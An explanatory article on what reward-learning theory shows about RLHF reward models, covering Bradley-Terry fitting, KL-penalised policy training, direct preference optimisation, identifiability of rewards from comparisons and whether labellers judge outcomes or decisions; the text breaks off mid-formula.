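# What Reward-Learning Theory Showed about RLHF Reward Models

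## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. Engineers train a neural network, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it was given, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. RLHF is now a standard stage in building chatbots, though laboratories also take rewards from AI judges and automatic checks. From 2022 on, some academics who had worked on the related problem of inferring what people want from what they do began to study what reward models learn. Their theorems and experiments concern four assumptions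 that must hold for RLHF to produce a system that behaves as people want.

### Reward, policy and return

Suppose a tenant pastes a forty-page lease into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The chatbot might reply with one paragraph (answer A), two pages of bullet points (answer B), or any of a vast number of other texts. A *policy* is the rule that produces behaviour. Here the policy is the language model, which gives every possible answer a probability for a given prompt.

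A *reward function* gives each step or output a number for how good it is. The tenant's might give A a 3 and B a 2. Nobody observes these numbers, and the tenant may never have thought in such terms. Researchers posit them to explain the tenant's choices. A *reward model* is a network that engineers fit to human comparisons so that its scores can stand in for the unseen reward function during training.

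The *return* is the sum of rewards over a whole course of behaviour. A single reply earns only one reward, so its return equals that reward. The two can differ when a system acts in several steps, such as opening the lease, searching for the local law and then writing a reply. If these steps earn 1, 0 and 2, the return is 3. Many analyses also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the same behaviour has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62.

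### Collecting the comparisons

Comparisons entered reinforcement learning well before chatbots. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern method to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, then scaled it up to deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for by hand and that few people could demonstrate.

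Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same with text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers and used the resulting model as the starting point for the later stages. The contractors next ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons.

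### Fitting the reward model

To get from picks to numbers, one has to assume something about how people choose. Nearly all of this work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

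The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

For the lease, A's reward exceeds B's by 1, and $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, so the formula predicts that 73% of choices go to A. It would predict an even split for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and more than 99% for a gap of 5.

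Fitting runs the formula backwards. Engineers adjust the network's parameters, written $\phi$, until the picks that people made are as probable as possible under the formula (the method of maximum likelihood). This amounts to minimising the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and the average runs over the data. Suppose 73 of 100 labellers choose A, and let $d$ be the gap that the network assigns. The average loss on this pair is $-0.73\log\sigma(d) - 0.27\log(1-\sigma(d))$. Its slope in $d$ is $\sigma(d) - 0.73$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.73$, which gives $d = \log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. A 73% choice rate therefore implies a gap of about 1.

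Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. The comparisons therefore do not fix a zero point, so engineers choose one. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The other feature is that the fitted gap measures how *consistently* people choose, but is treated as a measure of how *strongly* they prefer one answer. If 99% of labellers reject an answer for a glaring typo, the typo lowers its reward by 4.6 units. If a summary omits a ruinous clause and only 55% of labellers choose the complete version, the omission lowers its reward by 0.2. Whether this interpretation is right depends entirely on the formula. Christiano and colleagues used a variant that assumes labellers answer at random 10% of the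 time, because people make some mistakes even when the better option is obvious. A 94% choice rate implies a gap of 2.8 under the plain formula and 4.5 under their variant.

### Training the policy

With the reward model in hand, engineers train the policy to score well on it. They do not let it chase the score without restraint, since the reward model is only accurate on text resembling what the labellers saw. The usual objective subtracts a cost for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model that training started from:

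$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. InstructGPT's training used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that raises the probability of high-scoring answers in small steps.

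The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and a divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$: the reference policy, with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over the penalty strength, and then rescaled.

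In the lease example, suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the reference policy produces each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of A become $e^1$ to 1, and the trained chatbot gives the short summary 73% of the time, exactly as often as labellers prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1, so the chatbot almost never gives the long summary, even though labellers chose it 27% of the time. Training with a weak penalty can also override a strong tendency in the reference policy. If the reference policy gave the short summary only 1% of the time, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would still bring it above 99%.

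The reward's undetermined zero point has no effect at this stage. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels that factor.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the same solution to express the reward as $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term cancels in any comparison between answers to the same prompt, so one can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and fit the policy directly to the labels, with no separate reward model. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is much simpler to run. But questions about the reward model still apply because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO still assumes that a single numerical utility lies behind the choices and that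 the Bradley-Terry formula links this utility to the choices.

### Where the questions came from

Most of the people who examined these assumptions came from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it. In an early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Any given behaviour fits a large set of reward functions. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

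Inferring reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about how the two are related, such as that people act optimally, or optimally with some noise. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, observes that the standard assumptions are well known to be wrong in most applications, but that little research had examined the consequences.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended these worries to RLHF by treating many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing each option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. When someone demonstrates a task, the set contains every course of action they might have shown. When someone compares two outputs, the set contains only those two, and the general formula becomes Bradley-Terry. Because the framework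 treats a labeller clicking on the better summary and a driver demonstrating a turn as making the same kind of choice, two questions long asked about demonstrations also apply to comparisons, namely which rewards are consistent with the choice and what happens if the person did not choose in the assumed way.

Much of the later work comes from a few overlapping groups. At Oxford, Skalse and Abate studied both questions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between reward functions cannot be detected even with unlimited data, including comparisons. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how much a slightly wrong model of behaviour can distort the inferred reward.

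Russell, a co-author of the 2022 paper on invariance, led much of the work at Berkeley with Anca Dragan. They and others, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, studied cooperative inverse reinforcement learning there. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a two-player game in which only the human knows the reward and the robot has to learn it as they play. Christiano and colleagues had noted that their own method could count as a special case in which the human can only state preferences.

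After moving to MIT, Hadfield-Menell worked with two Berkeley researchers on *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which examines what happens when the labels depend on something the reward model is never given, such as who the labeller was. Leon Lang in Amsterdam worked with Russell, Dragan and others at Berkeley on *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which is about labellers who see only part of what a system did.

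In the group around the University of Texas at Austin, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had been training agents on people's direct feedback since 2009. With Scott Niekum and others, they then turned to the choice formula. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) asked whether people judge a stretch of behaviour by the rewards collected in it, as nearly all RLHF work had assumed, or by the quality of the decisions in it.

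### Four premises

One can set out the case for RLHF as an argument, and each of these lines of research then bears on a particular step.

1. *Comparisons determine the reward.* Anyone who knew how often people would choose each output over each other output would know the reward function, or at least as much of it as affects which policy is best.
2. *People choose by the assumed formula.* Their choice rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the sum of rewards in what they are comparing.
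3. *The labels express one set of preferences.* A single reward function lies behind all of them, whoever gave the label and whatever instructions they had.
4. *Labellers see what was done.* They judge the behaviour itself and not a partial view of it.

If all four hold, the trained policy is the one people want.

Because labellers see the behaviour, their choices are about the behaviour. Because they share one set of preferences, there is one reward function to find. Because they choose by the formula, each choice rate converts into a reward gap, as 73% converted into 1. Because these gaps determine all that matters about the reward, a policy that is optimal for the reward model is also optimal for the people. Lang and colleagues, building on the Oxford results, state the central step as a theorem. When people see everything and choose by the formula, their choice rates determine the return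 of every course of behaviour up to one added constant, and therefore the optimal policy.

Even if its premises are granted, the argument is an idealisation, because it requires unlimited comparisons, a network flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the optimum. With a KL penalty, "the one people want" must also mean the best compromise between their reward and staying near the reference policy. "People" here means the people who gave the labels. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure matched the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

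Ordinary training data also makes it hard to tell which premise has failed. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which has at least two possible explanations if we assume for simplicity that every comparison was equally difficult. One is that all labellers preferred short summaries but chose with some noise, picking the short one about 84% of the time. Another is that 84% of labellers always chose the short summary and 16% always chose the long one. In either case, two labellers drawn at random would agree on about 73% of pairs. The loss is also the same, so the reward model learns the same gap of about 1.6 in favour of the short summary. That gap correctly estimates what everyone wants in the first case, but matches no labeller's preferences in the second. To distinguish the two cases, one would have to ask the same people again and keep track of who gave each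 answer.

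## What comparisons can determine about a reward

The first premise in the case for RLHF is that comparisons determine the reward, or at least the part of it that affects which policy is best. Mathematics can settle much of this without an experiment, because the premise is about what unlimited labels would reveal. Skalse and colleagues worked out what many kinds of data can determine about the reward. Their results assume the other three premises.

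### When ambiguity does harm

A kind of data *identifies* a reward function if an unlimited amount of it would rule out every other reward function. Comparisons rarely achieve this, but most uses of a reward do not need it. Skalse and colleagues therefore sort all possible reward functions into groups, putting two functions in the same group if they would generate exactly the same data. No amount of data can separate the members of a group, so a learning algorithm could end up with any of them. The question is then whether all the members would give the same result in the intended use. If $f(R)$ is the data that a reward function $R$ generates, and $g(R)$ is whatever one wants to compute from it, such as the best policy, the ambiguity is harmless when

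$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

The tenant's reward is 3 for the short summary and 2 for the long one. A reward function that gives them 103 and 102 generates the same labels, with 73% of choices going to the short summary. One that gives them 30 and 20 does not, since a gap of 10 would make nearly every labeller choose the short one. All three functions work equally well for picking the better summary. But the difference between 3 and 103 could matter a great deal when deciding whether either summary is good enough to send, and we can't tell from the labels which value is correct.

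### Potential shaping

For behaviour with several steps, the main ambiguity is a change called *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Assign a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every situation $s$ the system can be in, using zero for situations in which the task is over. Then change the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and arriving in $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

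where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each step gains the discounted potential of the situation it leads to and loses the potential of the situation it leaves.

The chatbot in the earlier example earns rewards of 1, 0 and 2 for opening the lease, searching the local law and writing a reply. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 2.62. If the potential is 0 at the start and end, 5 once the lease is open and 3 once the chatbot has also found the law, the three rewards become 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3 and 2 − 3 = −1. Opening the lease now looks very good and writing the reply looks harmful, but the return is still 5.5 − 0.9 × 2.3 − 0.81 × 1 = 2.62.

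Potential shaping changes the total reward of every course of behaviour from a given start by the same amount, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, leaving only the potential of the starting situation. Skalse and colleagues prove that if labellers' noisy comparisons of whole courses of behaviour follow the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited labels determine the reward function except for potential shaping that has the same potential at every starting situation. The labels also do not determine the rewards of steps that the system can never reach.

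This ambiguity is harmless for choosing a policy because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, which preserves their full ranking. The full ranking matters because training seldom finds the best policy. An engineer who inspected the learned rewards step by step could still wrongly conclude that labellers disliked the reply.

### Why noisy choices reveal more than noiseless ones

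Comparisons of short segments can remove even this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues allow segments of any length, including an empty one in which nothing happens and whose return is zero. If a share $P$ of labellers would rather see a particular step than nothing at all, then $P = \sigma(R)$, where $R$ is the reward of that step, and so

$$R = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If 73% of labellers prefer a step to nothing, that step has a reward of 1. Comparing every step with nothing in this way gives the entire reward function, except for steps that cannot happen.

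Comparisons can reveal how much better one option is than another only because labellers make mistakes. Labellers who never erred would all choose the better option, whether it was better by 0.1 or by 100. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the error rate falls as the gap grows, so the gap can be inferred from the error rate. This inference holds only to the extent that people err in the way the formula assumes. Skalse and colleagues caution that their results "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise".

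Noiseless choices can sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards too. If labellers are always indifferent between one step of one kind and two successive steps of another kind, the first kind must be worth 1 + $\gamma$ times as much as the second. In environments without such ties, noiseless labels may reveal only which steps are better than which others, and which are better than nothing. The table gives the results for five kinds of data, where a "best policy" means one for the environment that the labels came from.

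| What labellers compare | Labels | What unlimited labels leave open | Enough to find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length (Theorem 3.8) | Noisy | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Whole courses of behaviour (Theorem 3.9) | Noisy | Potential shaping; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Segments of any length (Theorem 3.10) | Noiseless | Rewards of impossible steps and the scale; in some environments, everything but the order and signs of the rewards | Not always |
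| Whole courses of behaviour (Theorem 3.11) | Noiseless | At least potential shaping, the scale and rewards of unreachable steps | Not always |
| Lotteries over whole courses of behaviour (Theorem 3.12) | Noiseless | Potential shaping, the scale and rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |

Knox and colleagues give a simple case in which noiseless labels are not enough to determine the best action. An agent can take a sure reward of 0 or gamble, with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a positive amount. If the win is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the win is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should decline. Labellers who compare the three possible outcomes without error will rank the win above the sure reward and the sure reward above the loss in both cases, so the labels are identical even though the best action differs.

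With Bradley-Terry noise, the two cases do differ, but only slightly. When labellers compare the win with the sure thing, they choose wrongly about 2 times in 100,000 if the win is 11, and about 12 times in 100,000 if it is 9. Distinguishing these rates using this pair alone takes tens of thousands of labels. In 50,000 labels, labellers would make about 1 mistake on average in the first case and 6 in the second. If we guessed 11 when there were at most two mistakes, and 9 otherwise, we would be wrong about 5% of the time in either case.

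Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every mistake reflects the size of the gap. If labellers also pressed the wrong button by accident once in a thousand comparisons, these slips would outnumber the informative mistakes by at least eight to one. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of responses were random, so they evidently expected far more slips than that.

Other comparisons can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there were four more outcomes, spaced evenly between the sure thing and the win. Labellers could compare neighbours, which would be only about 2 units apart, so mistakes would be common enough to make each gap easy to estimate. About 650 labels in total would then be enough to distinguish a win of 9 from a win of 11 by adding up the five gaps, with the same 5% error rate. In practice, large gaps between outputs can therefore be learned mainly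 by comparing neighbours along a chain of intermediate outputs.

Labellers could also judge the gamble directly, by comparing "an even chance of losing 10 or winning this" with "nothing for sure". A single correct answer would settle what the agent should do. This is the lotteries case in the table's last row. It follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument that people's choices between lotteries reveal how much they value outcomes, up to a shift and a scale. Ordinary labels rarely have this form, because labellers usually see one outcome rather than the odds of each possible outcome.

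The problem can also arise without chance. In another construction by Knox and colleagues, an agent can leave at once or take a two-step detour. Suppose leaving at once gives a reward of −10. If each step of the detour gives −4, the detour totals −8 and is the better route. If each step gives −6, it totals −12 and is the worse one. In both cases, labellers who compare single steps without error prefer a detour step to the immediate exit. Comparing the whole detour with the exit would distinguish the two cases, but that requires comparing two steps with one.

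### Adding a constant to every step

When all segments have the same length, even noisy labels can leave a serious ambiguity about the reward. Suppose an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes each step worth +1, and the agent then does best by staying away from the goal for as long as possible. But if labellers compare two five-step segments, this change raises both returns by 10 and leaves the difference between them the same, so neither the labels nor their error rates can show which reward function is right.

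Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their own experiments. In grid worlds where episodes could end at different times, the standard method performed catastrophically with both simulated and human labels unless they added a stopgap. But if every episode lasts exactly 100 steps, the shift adds 200 to every return and does no harm. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length.

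Noisy comparisons of segments determine the reward of every possible step when the segments can differ in length, as the theorem allows. If all segments have the same length, comparisons cannot detect a constant added to the reward of every step. Segments of unequal length make it detectable. Suppose every step has the same reward, either −1 or +1. When labellers compare one step with an empty segment, 27% choose the step if its reward is −1 and 73% if it is +1. When they compare a segment of two steps with one of five, 95% choose the shorter segment if each step's reward is −1 and 5% if it is +1.

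The theorem about whole courses of behaviour is also consistent with this. Skalse and colleagues treat a finished task as one that stays forever in a final situation and earns zero there. Adding 2 to the reward for each step before the end doesn't change those zeros, so it changes the difference in total reward between a short course and a long one, and labels can reveal the addition. Collecting labels on complete episodes of different lengths would therefore solve the problem in principle. Asking people whether a single step by a robot is better than nothing would too, though it is hard to see how a labeller would answer.

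Knox and colleagues also note that single-step data cannot show how much people discount later rewards. Suppose a chatbot can reply now for a reward of 2, or spend one step on research and then reply for a reward of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delayed reply is worth 2.7, so researching first is better. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth 1.5, so replying now is better. Labels on single replies are the same in both cases. This does not matter for a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops, but an engineer who used the same reward model to train an agent over many steps could not infer the discount factor from the labels and would have to choose it another way.

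### Using the reward in a new environment

Engineers often learn a reward in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another, such as on a real robot. Skalse and colleagues prove that some kinds of data give no guarantee that the learned reward will still be accurate when the probabilities of outcomes change. Suppose an action leads to outcome U or outcome V with equal chance, and the true rewards are 4 and 0, so the action is worth 2 on average. Someone who sees only which actions a person takes can learn at most this average, so rewards of −58 for U and 62 for V fit the observations equally well. If U has a 60% chance in the new environment, the true average becomes 2.4, but the average under the alternative rewards becomes −10.

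The same argument works for any number in place of −10. The two unknown rewards have to satisfy only two equations, one for the average in each environment, and these have a solution whenever the odds differ. The theorem states that, in general, the learned reward could have any average value in the new environment for every action whose odds differ between the two.

This result holds only if rewards can depend on the *successor state*, the situation in which the action ends. If the reward depended only on the starting situation and the action, nobody could lower it for U and raise it for V, and the ambiguity would disappear. But that would mean assuming that people do not care which outcome chance produces.

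The result also requires data that reveal only averages, as demonstrations do. Comparisons between actual outcomes reveal more, because a labeller who sees U next to V reveals the gap between them. This holds as long as labellers judge outcomes and not the decisions that led to them. Comparisons cannot help with situations that never arose in the old environment, where, as Skalse and colleagues note, the learned reward depends mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to generalise.

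### A separate constant for every prompt

When a chatbot answers a single prompt, the prompt is the starting situation and the answer is the only step. The potential after the answer is zero, so potential shaping subtracts $\Phi(x)$ from the reward of every answer to prompt $x$. In the theorem about whole courses of behaviour, the potential had to be the same at every start because labellers also compared courses with different starts. RLHF labellers compare only answers to the same prompt, so the amount subtracted can differ from one prompt to the next.

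Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone. Differences of this kind are the only ones that comparison labels cannot detect, and also the only ones that leave the KL-penalised policy unchanged. As with the undetermined zero point, the policy is unchanged because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ is the same for every answer, so dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels it. Every answer to a prompt earns the same bonus $f(x)$, so the bonus gives no reason to prefer one answer to another.

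Direct preference optimisation relies on this match. Since all the members of a group lead to the same policy, it only needs to find one of them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every group has a member for which the normalising sum $Z(x)$ equals 1 for every prompt. This member is unique, and it equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the policy $\pi$ that is optimal under it. Searching over policies therefore misses no reward function that the labels could support. In the lease example, with a penalty strength of 1 and a reference policy that writes each summary half the time, the rewards 3 and 2 become 0.38 and −0.62, which still differ by 1.

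These normalised rewards are hard to interpret outside their prompt. A reward of zero means only that training did not change an answer's probability, which is little indication of the answer's quality.

The constant can affect how smoothly training runs, though it does not affect where training should end up. If every answer to a prompt scores around 50, an update that rewards whatever answer the policy wrote will make good and bad answers alike more likely. These effects cancel out over enough samples, but until then they add a lot of noise. Rafailov and colleagues point out that earlier projects reduced this noise by subtracting the score of a human-written answer as a rough estimate of the missing constant.

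### Where shift and scale still matter

The constants can cause errors once someone compares scores across prompts. An engineer might discard the lowest-scoring tenth of a dataset, or let a chatbot send any reply that scores above 1 and refer the rest to a person. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that if labellers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's, even though the network will still score both and neither score will look wrong.

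Liu and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. One is to normalise the scores, and the other is to use only the comparisons they imply. Normalisation is a convention and adds no information. If engineers set the average score for each prompt to zero, a prompt with only terrible answers gets the same average as one with only excellent answers.

Judgments about single answers can supply information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each answer's value follows a bell curve with its own mean and spread. Comparisons alone cannot determine the mean or the spread. Both can be determined if one also knows how often the answer's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, say 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of judgments put the value above 0 and 50% put it above 1, the mean and the spread must both be 1. The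 two thresholds set the zero point and the scale for every answer that has such judgments.

Whether a reward model needs to get more than the order of answers right depends on how it is used. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the right order is enough, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This is correct if a chatbot drafts several answers to a prompt and sends the one with the highest score. In KL-penalised training, however, the sizes of the gaps between rewards determine how far the policy moves. Multiplying all rewards by 2 has the same effect as halving the penalty, so engineers can correct it by adjusting the penalty, but that adjustment can't correct a transformation that stretches some gaps more than others.

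*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on Bradley-Terry rewards can strongly favour one answer over another even when people would hardly notice the difference. Suppose labellers prefer one answer to a good reference reply 99% of the time, and a second answer to the same reply 99.9% of the time. The two answers' Bradley-Terry rewards differ by 2.3, so training with a penalty strength of 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10. The paper proposes using $\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward instead, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference reply. This keeps the order of the answers but multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

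A curved transformation like this one makes the constant matter again. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt would move all its answers to the flat part of the curve, where improvements count for little. Subtracting the reference score prevents this, because any constant appears in both terms and cancels. Someone must then choose the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores. These choices are reasonable, but they depend on a judgment about what counts as good enough, which the comparisons did not determine.

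Scale matters most when engineers add several reward models together. Each model's constant depends only on the prompt, so the constants still cancel when a plain sum is used to compare answers to the same prompt. But the models' relative scale determines how much of one quality the sum trades for another. If labellers agree more about which answer is less harmful than about which is more helpful, the harmlessness model will have larger differences in reward between answers and will dominate the sum, whether or not anyone thinks harmlessness is more important.

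A plain sum also lets one quality make up for another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer beats the reference reply 90% of the time on each of two qualities. Another beats it 99% of the time on one quality but only 45% on the other. The Bradley-Terry scores add up to 4.4 for both, so training on that sum does not favour the balanced answer. Adding the transformed scores favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8, because the sum then corresponds to the probability that an answer is good in *both* respects, assuming the two judgments are independent. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on about 86,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The transformed sum gave better results at every penalty strength they tried, as measured by a separate evaluator model.

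### One label for most pairs

The theorems assume that we know how often people would choose each option. This requires many labels for each pair, but large RLHF datasets typically have only one. A single label favouring the short summary doesn't record that 27% of people would have chosen the long one. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the fitted gap. This loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so the best fit for that pair in isolation is an infinite gap.

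The gaps stay finite because a network cannot set them one by one. It computes scores from features of the text, so similar texts get similar scores. If 100 different pairs of lease summaries each have one label, and the shorter summary wins 73 times, the network can learn a gap of about 1 for shortness, but only if its features represent the 100 pairs similarly. Generalisation across pairs thus replaces the repeated labels used in the theorems, and no theorem about comparisons guarantees that the network generalises well.

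There is some evidence that ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting partly recovers the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated labellers with known rewards and measured how well the sizes of the fitted gaps correlated with the true ones. The correlation was reliably above zero but well short of perfect.

The ResponseRank method adds information about how strong each preference is. Suppose a labeller takes 1.2 seconds to choose between two poems and 2.3 seconds to choose between two emails. Faster choices often indicate stronger preferences, so ResponseRank trains the network to put a larger reward gap between the two poems than between the two emails. It compares response times only within a group of similar labels, such as those from one labeller, because some people are slower than others. It uses only the order of the times, so it does not need a formula that converts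 seconds into reward.

Ranking preferences by strength can reveal how large reward differences are relative to each other, even without noise in the comparisons. In the gamble, the agent should accept exactly when the difference in reward between the win and nothing is larger than the difference between nothing and the loss. One correct label saying which of these two preferences is stronger would therefore settle whether to accept, which took 50,000 ordinary labels to determine.

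In the simulations, ResponseRank matched ordinary fitting while using 61% to 83% of the data. On real labels, the results depended on how preference strength was measured. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people labelled each pair of chatbot answers. When they measured strength by how much the four labellers agreed, the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points. When they used the labellers' own ratings of a preference as "slight" or "clear", the score rose by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times performed poorly, perhaps because they included the time labellers spent writing justifications and filling in other ratings.

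Agreement among four labellers is the best of these signals and the most expensive. It gives a coarse estimate of the choice rate, which single labels don't provide. The 3-point gain is therefore good evidence that the sizes of reward differences matter for reward models, but weaker evidence that engineers can recover them cheaply.

### Planning for the worst compatible reward

When better data are not available, one can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all reward functions that fit the labels. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary compatible reward function and treat it as the true one.

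Suppose noiseless labels have shown only that the win in the gamble is better than nothing, and we know from elsewhere that it is at most 30. The agent gambles with probability $q$. If the win is 30, the gamble gains 10 on average, so the agent forgoes $10(1-q)$. If the win is close to 0, the gamble loses about 5 on average, so the agent loses about $5q$. The larger of these two losses is smallest at $q = 2/3$, where both are about 3.3. If better data narrowed the win to between 9 and 11, the agent should gamble half the time, and its expected loss relative to the best choice would be at most 0.25.

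Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. It improves on the yes-or-no test that Skalse and colleagues use. The labels fail that test in both versions of the gamble because they do not determine the best action, but the size of the loss shows that the ambiguity is serious in one version and nearly negligible in the other.

The approach is still far from being usable for chatbots. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers only tasks of estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and they tested it in a small illustrative experiment. Its guarantee also requires the true reward function to be among those compatible with the labels. If people do not choose by the assumed formula, the labels may rule out the true reward function, and a policy that is safe under all the compatible ones may still do badly.

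## Whether people compare outcomes or decisions

The second premise in the case for RLHF is that people choose by the assumed formula, which uses the difference between two options' scores to predict how often people choose each one. When labellers compare single replies, the score is the reply's reward, but the right score is less obvious when they compare behaviour with several steps, like the video clips that Christiano and colleagues used. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a clip more by how good its decisions were than by the rewards in it, and they tested this on human labellers.

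### Two ways to score a segment

The usual score for a segment $\xi$ is its *partial return* $G(\xi)$, the sum of the rewards collected in it. The choice model is then

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\big(G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2)\big).$$

The alternative is *regret*, which measures how far the decisions in the segment fall short of optimal ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that anyone could expect to earn from situation $s$ onwards. If every action has a certain result, and later rewards count in full, then

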